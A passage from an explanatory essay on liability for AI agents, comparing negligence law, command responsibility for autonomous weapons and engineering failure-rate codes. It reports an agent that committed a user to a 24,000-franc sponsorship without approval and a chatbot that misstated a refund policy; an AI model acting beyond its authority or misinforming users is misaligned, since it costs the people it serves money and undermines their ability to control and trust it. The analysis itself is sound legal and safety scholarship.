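Hand also wrote that when some operators have thought a device necessary, they were right and the others too slack. Taken literally, this would let one nervous shop that checked every refund set the standard for all shops. The decision makes more sense given Hand's description of the radios as cheap, reasonably reliable and the only way to learn of some dangers. Restricting the agent's account access resembles the radios much more than 20,000 manual checks a month do.

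### What to compare the agent with

To decide whether relying on an agent was reasonable, a court needs a standard to compare the agent with. The retailer's own clerks get 2 per cent of refunds wrong, so an agent that gets 1 per cent wrong is an improvement. But if clerks at well-run shops got only 0.7 per cent wrong, and a rival agent 0.3 per cent, the retailer's agent would be better than the retailer's clerks, worse than a competent human and much worse than the best available system.

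The deployer's own process is the easiest comparison because the deployer may already have the records, and it shows whether delegation made customers worse off. However, a shop whose clerks perform badly could use this comparison to justify deploying an equally bad agent. Comparing the agent with a competent human avoids this problem and is consistent with how courts judge doctors. Evidence may be hard to find, since Herbosch notes that organisations often don't record how well their people perform. The retailer may know its clerks' error rate on refunds but not how often they disclose data.

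Herbosch also wants courts to consider what other AI systems could have achieved. In his example, a doctor who uses an agent that generally outperforms human doctors may still be negligent if the agent is outdated and worse than others available. If courts ignored those alternatives, nobody would have a legal reason to improve an agent once it was slightly better than a person. He also thinks refusing to use AI could sometimes be negligent, where a well-supervised system clearly does better than people.

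But the best available system is hard to identify, because one agent may pay claims too readily while another refuses valid ones. Rankings also change every few months, and the newest model has the shortest operating history. A deployer that always switched to the top-ranked system would keep discarding the evidence it had gathered about the old one. Herbosch accepts that an agent can perform worse than people or competing agents without anyone being negligent, because it may be cheaper or more widely available.

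No single comparison should decide the case, because the court is judging the deployer's decision, and the agent's performance is only part of that. Where the agent offers no other benefit, a competent human's performance seems a sensible minimum. Switching to a better system should be treated as one more precaution under the Hand formula. The rival agent would avoid 140 wrong refunds a month, worth $11,200, so switching is worthwhile if it costs less than that, including new tests.

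### Herbosch on voluntary reliance

Herbosch separates people who choose to rely on an agent from people who don't. A doctor who uses an agent to read scans chooses to rely on it, as does a client who replaces a lawyer with one. The doctor's patients may not know about the agent, and a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car did not choose to rely on the car.

In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) writes that users' accountability "should scale with their capacity to make informed deployment decisions". If only the deployer suffers, he thinks leaving it with the loss gives it a good reason to be careful, provided the developer has explained the agent's limits. Developers can't explain everything about a system they can't fully predict, so he would also make them strictly liable for much of the harm, with a reduction when the deployer was careless.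 Outsiders should be able to claim against both. He would keep the deployer under negligence law but hold it to a stricter standard the better informed it is, which would come close to strict liability in simple cases where the deployer knows the risks well.

This could reward ignorance, because testing an agent becomes a legal risk if deployers that test face a stricter standard than those that don't. The word "capacity" helps to answer this objection, since a retailer that could cheaply have run tests had the capacity to be informed. Courts would have to apply that reading consistently and ask what the deployer could reasonably have learned.

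Herbosch concedes another weakness. The Hand formula excuses a deployer from precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. When supervision is very expensive, the deployer may supervise little and owe nothing, and the victim bears the loss.

He also suggests relaxing the standard for people who oversee agents doing repetitive work, because nobody can concentrate on routine approvals all day. That seems fair to a clerk who misses an error in the four-hundredth refund of a shift, but it's less convincing for the retailer, which chose a safeguard that depends on the clerk's attention.

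### The "Reasonable Agent Standard"

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would put more of the burden on developers. In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and sets the goal but not the method, and would not automatically hold him responsible for a method he never approved.

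Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent Standard", developers would have to build four things into an agent:

- confirmation by a person before any high-risk action, meaning one that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences;
- information about the agent's sources and uncertainty when people may rely on its advice;
- regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal;
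- tamper-evident logs, which the deployer must preserve if it controls them.

A user who knowingly switches an agent to an autonomous mode may share the blame for any resulting harm, but the developer would still need safeguards for the agent's most consequential actions.

No court has adopted Yao's proposed standard. One advantage is that a court could look for these features without judging whether a model's output was reasonable. Yao admits that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, that people may start approving confirmation requests out of habit, and that the company most likely to be sued often controls the logs.

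Deployers face further problems. Almost everything a refund agent does affects a third party, so a strict reading would again require a clerk to approve every refund. An agent could also have all four features and still get one refund in ten wrong, so the features can't replace evidence about how often it fails. The contractor analogy also helps deployers less than it appears to, because hirers can be liable for choosing a contractor badly, as *Alonzo* confirms.

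### Court decisions and new legislation

In the best-known decision against a deployer, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal did not consider how often the chatbot was right. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a chatbot that only gives information is not an agent in the sense used here, but the same reasoning would cover an agent that misstates a refund policy.

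In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Florida in 2019 reached for a dropped phone, and his car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury held the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla contested the verdict. The jury's division suggests that a person who relies on an automated system can remain mostly to blame even when the system is defective.

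Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Yao describes this as the loss of a standalone defence. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to other people's fault, so the retailer could use its test records to show that it had been careful.

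Article 26 of the EU's AI Act is more specific, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must inform the provider and suspend use. Article 26 sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of tests. The retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, while an agent that screens job applicants would. The duties were originally set to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses.

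### Liability without fault

The rules on selection, supervision and entrustment impose liability only for fault. Employers are also strictly liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, however carefully they hired, but an AI agent is not legally an employee.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of negligence. A claimant must still prove the product was defective, though courts can presume this in some circumstances. The directive mostly concerns developers, but a deployer can count as a manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use or substantially modifies one. The directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not a breach of privacy alone, so it would not cover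 the retailer's disclosures.

Suppose the retailer has restricted the agent's access and one disclosure still occurs in every million requests, or about one every four years. Under negligence law, the retailer would probably owe nothing because it had taken every worthwhile precaution, and the customer would bear the loss. If the retailer were instead strictly liable for disclosures, it would pay $50,000 for each one, an average of $1,000 a month.

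Predictive confidence would then affect the retailer's costs but not its liability. Good evidence about the failure rate would help it decide whether to use the agent and how much insurance to buy. If the retailer believed the rate was one in a million when it was one in 20,000, it would pay $50,000 a month instead of the $1,000 it expected, however reasonable its mistake was. In negligence, a reasonable mistake could be a complete defence.

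## What a commander should have known

Military commanders rely on soldiers they cannot constantly watch. Under the doctrine of command responsibility in international criminal law, commanders can be convicted of their subordinates' crimes, even ones they did not order or join in, if they knew or should have known about them and did not prevent or punish them. The doctrine would not apply to a retailer in a dispute over refunds, but judges have argued for eighty years about how much a person in charge has to find out, and lawyers are now asking the same question about commanders who use autonomous weapons.

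In 1998, the trial judges in the *Čelebići* case, which a United Nations tribunal heard after the wars in the former Yugoslavia, listed the elements of command responsibility. A superior must have had effective control over a subordinate, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish the crime. The superior must also have known, or had reason to know, that the subordinate had committed a crime or was about to, and must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), adds that the crime must have resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly. Much of the argument has been about the knowledge element. Constructive knowledge means that the law treats commanders as knowing about a crime because they should have known.

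### From Yamashita to Bemba

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945, while Japanese troops there killed many thousands of civilians. At his trial, he said he had not known about the killings because American attacks had cut his communications. An American military commission sentenced him to death in December 1945. It reasoned that a commander could be criminally liable where atrocities were widespread and he had made "no effective attempt" to discover and control them. The US Supreme Court declined to intervene. Justice Murphy, dissenting, objected that nobody had accused Yamashita of knowing about the crimes. Lawyers still disagree about whether the commission convicted him because it believed he must have known or because he had failed to find out.

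Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, is narrower. Under Article 86(2), superiors are responsible if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that a subordinate was committing or going to commit a breach. On this wording, superiors can be at fault for failing to draw that conclusion only if they had information that pointed to it.

The appeal judges in *Čelebići* took a similar view in 2001. The case concerned a prison camp in Bosnia where guards had killed and tortured detainees. The judges held that the tribunal's statute did not punish a failure to acquire information, rejecting the prosecutors' argument that superiors who failed to keep themselves informed had "reason to know" of the crimes. A superior was liable only if available information gave notice of possible crimes. That information could be general, such as a report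 that some soldiers were violent or had been drinking before a mission, and the superior need not have read it. In the *Strugar* case of 2008, the same court required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry".

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if, "owing to the circumstances at the time", he or she should have known about the crimes. But a civilian superior is liable only after consciously disregarding information that "clearly indicated" those crimes.

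In 2009, the ICC's pre-trial judges held that "should have known" in the military rule gives commanders an active duty to find out what their troops are doing, even if no information about crimes has reached them. They were ruling in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic. That reading was never tested in the case, because the trial judges convicted Bemba in 2016 for crimes they found he actually knew about, and the appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, by three votes to two, mainly over whether he had taken reasonable measures.

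| Rule | Applies to | What suffices without actual knowledge | Can superiors be guilty if no information reached them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Yamashita* commission (1945) | Military commanders | Widespread crimes and no effective attempt to discover them | Apparently |
| Protocol I, Article 86(2) | Superiors | Information that should have led them to conclude that a breach was happening or coming | No |
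| *Čelebići* appeal (2001) | Military and civilian superiors | Available information giving notice of possible crimes | No |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(a), on the 2009 reading | Military commanders | Failure to find out what the circumstances required | Yes |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(b) | Other superiors | Conscious disregard of information clearly indicating crimes | No |

Suppose customers have written to the retailer's complaints inbox that the agent showed them strangers' addresses, and nobody has opened the messages. The retailer would have constructive knowledge under the *Čelebići* test, but probably not under the Rome Statute's rule for civilians, because nobody consciously disregarded the complaints. If the retailer had never set up an inbox, it would have constructive knowledge only under the 2009 reading. That reading resembles the "should know" standard in the law of entrustment,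 while *Čelebići* resembles "reason to know".

Under the *Čelebići* test, a court looks at the evidence a commander already had. Under the 2009 reading, it also looks at the evidence a careful commander would have gathered. Neither test specifies how much evidence would have been enough.

### A weapon is not a subordinate

The US Department of Defense, quoted in Sari (2026), defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. An older example is the Phalanx gun, which has defended warships since 1980 and finds, tracks and shoots at incoming threats by itself. Newer autonomous weapons attack people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, about two years ago, probably the first such deaths.

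Command responsibility fits autonomous weapons badly because it holds a superior responsible for someone else's crime. A crime usually requires a guilty mind, which a machine lacks, as Rethinking SLIC, a research project on international criminal law, points out. Weigend (2023), in *Convicting Autonomous Weapons?*, rejects the idea of convicting the weapon itself because criminal law requires a conscious moral agent. If the weapon commits no crime, the commander can't be held responsible under this doctrine for failing to prevent one.

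Even without that obstacle, prosecutors would have to show what the commander should have foreseen. Chris Jenks, a law professor writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, imagines a commander who sends out a crewed aircraft and an AI-enabled one. The crew and the AI system each mistake a school for an enemy command post and attack it. Jenks asks whether the same mistake could be reasonable for a person and unreasonable for a machine. The commander learns of both errors but sends the aircraft out again, and they keep hitting the wrong buildings. The commander might then be criminally liable, because the harm had become reasonably foreseeable.

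In practice too, a first failure makes later ones much easier to foresee. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile system classified a British jet as a threat. Its operators had about a minute to decide. They trusted the system and fired, killing both crew members. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot down an American jet and killed its pilot. These were accidents between allies, not war crimes, but a second mistaken shooting was clearly foreseeable after the British deaths.

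Jenks is less sure that the doctrine is fair to a commander when the weapon has not failed before. Armies may want a weapon to behave somewhat unpredictably, because predictable behaviour is easier for an enemy to counter. By the time the commander receives the weapon, its designers and testers have also decided how much risk to accept. Jenks therefore considers holding testers and buyers liable if they knew or should have known that the weapon might mistake a school for a command post and did nothing about it. If nobody could have foreseen the mistake, nobody would be guilty, as when a person makes an unforeseeable error.

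### Who answers for the weapon

The simplest reply is to treat the weapon as a tool and prosecute the commander for the attack itself. *Warfare* (2026) points out that the person who decided to use the weapon may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon, although blaming that person seems unfair when the machine did something unpredictable. The difficulty is then the commander's state of mind, because prosecutors must generally prove that a war crime was "willful". *War torts* (Crootof, 2016) explains that this means intent or, for some crimes, recklessness, and that an ordinary careless mistake is not enough.

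Some scholars would lower that bar. In *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, Vuletić (2025) proposes a new crime of negligently deploying an autonomous weapon. It could apply to designers as well as users, and to conduct that creates a substantial risk of harm even if no harm results. This would bring criminal law close to the negligence standard that a retailer already faces.

A commander might also be guilty of failing to stop an attack in progress. *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* bases this liability on control, and calls for a treaty obligation to keep weapons under human control so that somebody remains accountable. That obligation seems necessary to the argument, because a commander who cannot stop a weapon has not culpably failed to stop it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous system may act where communications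 fail, or faster than a commander can intervene.

Other lawyers would adapt command responsibility to AI. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want courts to recognise AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that developers, procurement officers and operators could also count as commanders. In *Autonomous cyber weapons and command responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) also stress that autonomy does not make a weapon independent of humans.

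This adaptation goes far beyond the text. Article 28 refers to crimes that forces or subordinates have committed, and Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. The adaptation would also leave the knowledge problem unsolved. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that the leading authority is against the view that commanders who know a system's documented capabilities should have known what it would do. A commander may also have no warning before a system acting at machine speed causes harm.

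Scharf and Bazzy focus mainly on software that recommends targets to people, such as the Israeli military's Lavender. A person still orders the strike, so that person could be guilty of a crime, though they may have sincerely believed the recommendation. Accounts differ on how closely people checked Lavender's recommendations. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, recounts press reports that people approved targets after about 20 seconds. It also includes the Israeli military's response that the reported figures were baseless and that Lavender only cross-references intelligence.

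Crootof accepts that some violations will involve no guilty human, and thinks nobody should go to prison for those. Crootof instead proposes "war torts", which would hold states accountable for serious violations of humanitarian law caused by their autonomous weapons, much as tort law developed to deal with industrial accidents. States choose the weapons and can afford to pay, and victims would not have to establish what one officer was thinking.

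Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that military AI creates no special problem for the existing law of state responsibility. States are already responsible for what their armed forces do, whether a soldier or a machine carried out the attack. This attributes the attack to the state, but a victim still has to show that the state broke the law, and an unforeseeable accident may not be a violation. War torts would add the most if they covered such accidents, though a victim would still need a court willing to hear a claim against a state.

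Accountability gaps may be narrower than they look. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) disputes the idea that mistakes in targeting inevitably leave such gaps. Commanders decide where and when to launch an autonomous weapon, and a prosecutor can examine those decisions without explaining what happened inside the software.

### When it pays not to ask

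In *I Plead Ignorance* (2026), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that the law can reward commanders for not examining their autonomous weapons too closely. Modern AI behaves in unpredictable and unintuitive ways, which gives users of these weapons more opportunities to stay ignorant of the risks to civilians. Kwik uses targeting scenarios to argue that this ignorance can continue even after the first civilian deaths. He then formalises the argument in a model of the user's state of mind, in which the user receives notice of an earlier incident and either pursues an inquiry or does not. On his analysis, users who want to avoid criminal liability have a reason to neglect monitoring and post-battle analysis, which are part of their duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

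An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A commander thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new type of drone has a hidden flaw. A flawed drone would hit a civilian vehicle on one sortie in 20, and a sound one on one sortie in 1,000. On its first sortie the drone hits an ambulance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is flawed rises to

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.85,

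and the risk on the next sortie is about 4 per cent.

By investigating, the commander might learn from the drone's logs that it mistakes vehicles with roof racks for rocket launchers. The commander would then know that another wrongful strike was almost certain if the drone were sent over a road full of such vehicles. Without reading the logs, the commander would know only of a 4 per cent risk.

Whether that ignorance helps the commander depends on the charge. For most crimes, the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, and ICC judges have interpreted its test for foreseen consequences as virtual certainty, which is far above a 4 per cent risk. That risk might be enough for a crime that requires only recklessness, because the commander knew about the ambulance and launched anyway. Under the 2009 reading of "should have known", leaving the logs unread would itself count against the commander.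 That standard discourages deliberate ignorance best, but it belongs to command responsibility, which requires a guilty human subordinate, so it probably doesn't apply to someone who used a machine.

The commander also benefits if a court considers each sortie separately, because a 4 per cent chance of striking a civilian vehicle on one sortie is much easier to dismiss than a nearly 80 per cent chance of at least one further strike over 50 more sorties.

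Commanders can lawfully investigate without incriminating themselves if they read the logs and then ground the drone or keep it away from that road. Ignorance is useful mainly to those who want to keep using the weapon as before, though in wartime that may be most commanders.

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on civilian harm from teams of people and AI, holds that uninformed people are morally blameworthy only if their own actions kept them from being informed. Some criminal courts similarly treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. They usually require proof that the accused suspected the truth and avoided confirming it, which is hard to find when a strange failure has several plausible explanations.

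Kwik has also proposed a way for armed forces to learn from failures. The Asser Institute's *[New publication] ‘Iterative assessment’* (2025) describes its two mechanisms, "Iterative Review" and "Iterative Assessment in Deployment". Forces would record how a system performs in the field, identify risks that earlier reviews missed and change their procedures before using the system again. Kwik accepts that the first failure may be unforeseeable, but argues that forces must prevent a repeat once the risk is known and foreseeable.

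The word "known" is the weak point, because if the duty to prevent repeats began only when somebody understood the risk, the commander who left the logs unread would never owe it. The incident itself has to trigger the inquiry, and somebody other than the commander should probably conduct it. The Cove suggests a similar approach for strikes that AI recommends, in which an automatic review records the model, its stated confidence and the checks people made, then goes to a higher formation. A court could also presume that a commander who skipped a required inquiry knew whatever it would have revealed. That would remove the incentive not to inquire, but it would be harsh on a unit that lost its logs under fire, and criminal courts are wary of presumptions against the accused.

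A retailer has less to gain from ignorance, because courts already consider what it should have known when they decide negligence claims. Its staff may still avoid investigating a strange disclosure if the only likely result is a document that a claimant's lawyer can use.

### Outdated data and the Minab strike

A terrible strike can happen even when a system behaves predictably. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a think-tank paper, describes Maven as a system that helps operators identify and strike targets, with approvals passing through the chain of command. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that press accounts citing US officials had attributed the strike to outdated intelligence,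 ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

Each explanation would raise a different question about what commanders should have known. If an old record listed the school as a military site, the software could have worked as designed and still recommended it. Commanders would have to explain why nobody checked the age of the record, and testing the software's behaviour would not have helped. If warnings were ignored, they would be the kind of available information that mattered in *Čelebići*. If the software instead selected the school for reasons nobody anticipated, investigators would need to examine how the military had tested it. The public evidence does not establish which of these happened, so the strike cannot be used as an example of an unpredictable AI system.

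### Reviews before first use

Criminal trials happen after people have died, but states also have duties before they use a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers therefore have to consider where forces will use the weapon, because one that is lawful against ships at sea might be unlawful in a city.

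Schuller (2019) asks how confidently people can establish in advance that a weapon will kill the people and destroy the objects they intend. Like any claim about an agent, the answer holds only for a stated use. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* adds that it also depends on who is using the weapon.

The results of a weapons review can matter in court. *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial* connects rigorous testing and clear records of a weapon's reliability with the high threshold for convicting individuals. If the records show that a drone confuses ambulances with troop carriers, a commander who has read them cannot easily plead ignorance. The same records can also protect a commander who used the weapon only as the reviewers had approved. Much of the responsibility for learning how the weapon behaves then falls on the state, which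 can test it far more thoroughly than an officer in the field can.

A weapons review can go out of date in the same way as the retailer's 400 test cases. The Cove describes an ongoing debate about whether systems that recommend targets need another Article 36 review after the model is updated, retrained or replaced.

The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but it has its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued on 25 January 2023. Designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and more testing after the system changes. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive systems. The directive does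 not specify how often a weapon may fail.

### The Geneva draft

States have been discussing rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the convention's expert group, would prohibit using these weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Under the draft, states should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. They should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon chooses targets, and must have effective ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law.

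The prohibition concerns a weapon's effects, so a commander might satisfy it without predicting each decision the weapon makes. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes the maker of the drones used near Bakhmut as saying of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The commander could anticipate and limit the effects well enough if only enemy soldiers were there, but if a family might be sheltering there, knowing that everyone in the area would die would be a reason not to launch.

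A later draft, from July 2026, goes further than the December text, which required no particular predictability of the functions that identify, select and attack targets. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which comments on the July draft, those functions must be "adequately predictable and reliable". States would also have to test weapons in realistic and variable environments.

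The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted to ban weapons that target people and restore a rule limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank will still be a military target when the weapon reaches it, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon. Choosing targets whose status doesn't change lets a commander predict more about an attack, even with the same weapon.

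By August 2026 over 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty. Others were not. Turkey said at the group's final session that the text's references to human control create no new legal standards and that the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty, according to a United Nations transcript.

The convention's 128 member states met in November for a Review Conference, which decides by consensus. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The meeting ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument and have experts report back in 2028. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports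 that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The eventual rules could be binding or optional. If they keep the phrase "adequately predictable and reliable", states will still have to decide what failure rate counts as adequate.

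## Tolerable failure rates in engineering codes

Engineers who design aircraft and chemical plants have been deciding what failure rate is low enough since at least the 1960s. They determine the tolerable failure rate from the harm a failure would cause. It is the highest rate that a code, regulator or decision-maker allows for harm of that severity.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical and programmable safety equipment, such as a system that shuts down an overheating reactor. Under the standard, engineers assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to the risk. A chart in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* bases the level on the severity of the harm (from a minor injury to many deaths), how often people are exposed, whether they could avoid the harm, and how likely the dangerous event is.

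The standard, published by the IEC, lists its targets in two tables because engineers count failures in two ways. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes a low-demand system as one that has to act no more than once a year. The target for these systems is a probability of failing when needed. Systems that act more often, or continuously, have a target rate of dangerous failures per hour.

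| Level | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

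Suppose a reactor overheats once every ten years and its owner will tolerate an explosion once in 5,000 years. The shutdown system can then fail no more than once in 500 overheatings, so it must meet safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

The two columns describe similar levels of danger. A system that is needed once a year and fails one time in ten allows an accident about once every 88,000 hours, which is close to the hourly limit for SIL 1. But the figures mean little without their units. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, give the SIL 4 limit as a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. That is ten times stricter than the standard's upper limit if it is the chance of failing when needed, but a thousand times looser if it is an hourly rate.

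### One in a billion flight hours

The US aviation regulator sorts aircraft failures by severity in the same way. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
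| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to Concorde. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faulty systems caused a tenth of them, which gave an allowance of one in 10 million hours for all systems together. They assumed an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

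The target of one in a billion flight hours applies to each possible catastrophic failure separately, though people often quote it as a total for all of them. An aircraft with 100 such possible failures, each exactly at the limit, would have one catastrophe every 10 million hours. A fleet of 5,000 of these aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, would have about 50. Real fleets have far fewer, presumably because most systems fail much less often than the limit allows. The FAA treats the figures as aids to engineering judgement, not as accident-rate goals, and does not accept a calculated one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

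### Software without a failure rate

Engineers can calculate these probabilities for hardware because parts wear out at measurable rates. *IEC 62061*, a summary of a related machinery standard by the automation company Pilz, applies the hourly limits to random hardware failures. Software instead fails when an input exposes a design mistake, and every copy fails on the same input. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* (2022) distinguishes components with known failure rates from software and other complex systems, for which engineers have no agreed way to calculate a failure rate.

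Aviation authorities therefore regulate how software is developed. The main guidelines are DO-178B and its 2011 successor, DO-178C. Software is assigned a level from A to E according to the worst failure it could contribute to, and the level determines which objectives apply, such as reviewing the requirements and tracing each one to code and tests. DO-178B has 66 objectives for level A, 65 for B, 57 for C and 28 for D. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* advises manufacturers using DO-178C to satisfy every objective for the assigned level. The contents list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) puts statistical models of software reliability and a product's service history under "Alternative Methods".

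This leaves a puzzle, which Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, calls a conundrum. The tolerable rates are about how often something fails, while the objectives are about whether the code is correct. Why should more checking for correctness make failures rarer? Rushby favours an answer from the researchers Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, who consider the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long people use it. Perfect software never fails, so

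probability of failure = probability of imperfection × probability of failure if imperfect.

As a hypothetical example, if a program has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, and an imperfect one would fail once in 1,000 uses, the probability of failure on any given use is one in 100,000. More checking raises the chance that the program is perfect and so lowers the probability of failure, even though nobody has measured a failure rate.

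The approach has a good record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to a software error. He partly credits other factors, including the industry's thorough accident investigations, its slow pace of change and the long experience of its few suppliers. He also points out that most software errors come from wrong requirements, which checks against those requirements won't reveal. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after software, working largely as specified, repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to one faulty sensor.

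### Redundancy and limits on function

Under US aircraft design rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. Designers must assume that any one part will fail during a flight and make sure the aircraft survives. One way to do this is redundancy, such as installing two independent hydraulic systems that can do the same job.

Redundancy only works if the failures are independent. If a refund agent and a second model checking its work each miss one error in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss one error in 10,000. If both misread the same unusual orders, the second model adds almost no protection. The FAA counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two copies of the same language model would fail that test, and models from different developers might too, because they are trained on much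 of the same text.

Designers can also limit the damage a failure can do. The retailer could cap refunds at $200, or use ordinary software to restrict the agent to one customer's account. An instruction in the agent's prompt is a much weaker limit, because it works only when the agent follows it.

People are another safeguard, but the FAA doesn't think anyone can yet calculate the probability of crew error. Manufacturers may count on the crew to correct a failure if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. Neither condition holds for a clerk who approves hundreds of refunds a day with nothing to mark the bad ones.

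### Safety cases and reasonable practicability

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use, made up of claims, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. Rushby regards a standard such as DO-178B as a generic safety case whose argument nobody wrote down. The committee that wrote the standard presumably had reasons for each objective, but a manufacturer that satisfies all of them may still miss a danger in its own system that the committee never considered. An explicit safety case can address that danger, and it leaves more room for new technology.

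The weakness of a safety case is that people can write a persuasive argument for a system they have already decided is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An independent review found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless. A safety case for an AI agent therefore needs a reviewer who is willing to reject it.

British law adds a duty to keep reducing risk. Employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers call a risk that meets this test "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer can omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The regulator's guidance treats a yearly risk of death of one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for the public, as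 roughly the limit of what is tolerable. It generally treats a yearly risk below one in a million as acceptable. Between these levels, employers must still take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable.

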